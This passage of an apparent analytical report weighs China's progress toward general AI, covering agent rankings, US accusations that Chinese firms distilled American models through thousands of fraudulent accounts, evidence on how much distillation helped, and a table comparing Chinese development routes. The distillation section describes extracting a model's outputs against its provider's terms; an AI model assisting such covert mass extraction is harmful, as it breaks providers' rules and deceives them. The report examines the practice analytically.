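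The ranking also compares whole agents, which combine a language model with software that plans the work, searches the literature and runs experiments. A team can therefore win by writing better software around another company's model. The Zhejiang team earned first place, but the result is weak evidence that Chinese models reason better than Claude.

### The dispute over distillation

Some American officials doubt that China's progress is its own. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A company can send a stronger model millions of questions and train its own model to give similar answers. It can also use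 the stronger model to grade its own model's work.

The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

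In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). It is standard, and American companies distill their own large models into cheaper ones. But this defense doesn't address the complaint, which is about using someone else's model without permission. DeepSeek replied more specifically in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company said it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it used contained some AI-generated text.

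It is harder to establish how much distillation helps than whether it happens. Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who calls it the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 7 billion. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, more than 2,000 times as many. A few billion good tokens could still make a large difference, because a model gets most of its knowledge from the trillions and then learns to reason and use tools from a much smaller amount of carefully chosen material.

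*On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* suggests that Moonshot distilled largely from Fable 5, but calls distillation "clearly nothing close to the whole story". The dates support that assessment, since Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. A model of that size takes much longer to train, so Fable 5 could have influenced only the last stages.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor hacking results. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a company that trained its model on their models' answers would get few good examples. This is plausible, but it would not explain why K3 is also far behind in advanced mathematics, since American models answer mathematics questions freely. Moonshot may have concentrated on the office and programming tasks that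 its customers pay for.

If GLM-5.2 can repair a program, that test result is valid even if the model learned the skill through distillation. But distillation makes a small lag weaker evidence that Chinese companies could reach general AI first on their own, since a company that relies on a stronger model has nobody to copy once it takes the lead. Yao Shunyu's claim that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a proven approach fits the evidence well, but finding the approach takes a different skill. If American companies manage to cut off Chinese access to their models and the lag grows well beyond eight months, distillation was probably a major reason the lag had been small, whereas if the lag stays the same, it probably wasn't.

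There is some evidence of independent work. DeepSeek published R1's trial-and-error training method, and other researchers reproduced the main effect on smaller models. K3's lead in web design shows that a Chinese model can outperform its supposed teacher model in at least one skill.

### Which route has produced capable systems

| Route | Leading example | What outsiders can examine | What they have found |
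|---|---|---|---|
| Large models | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | Downloadable models and many independent tests | Strong in many fields, usually 4 to 8 months behind |
| Brain-inspired AI | SpikingBrain | The smaller model's weights and a technical report | An efficient conversion of an existing language model |
| Virtual agents | Tong Tong | Demonstrations and papers | No independent measure of general ability |
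| Humanoid robots | UBTech's Walker | Factory trials | A few limited jobs, at about half a person's efficiency |

Only the large models have broad abilities that outsiders have verified. GLM-5.2, for example, often does well whether it is given a chemistry question, a broken program or a simulated computer network. No other kind of Chinese system comes close to that range.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other routes. Most of the tests consist of text and code, which suits language models, and the companies behind those models have far more money than BIGAI. A robot that could look after an unfamiliar kitchen for a day would score zero on PortBench but would still be a remarkable advance toward general AI. However, nobody following the other routes has built such a robot, and their supporters could arrange a test like this whenever they had a system that might pass it.

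The routes are also less separate than their supporters suggest. CASIA built SpikingBrain from Alibaba's language model, the most advanced robots use language models to interpret instructions, and Qiushi Engine runs on a language model. If embodied or brain-inspired AI succeeds in China, it will probably include a large language model. Zhu would find that harder to accept than Huang Tiejun or Xu Bo would.
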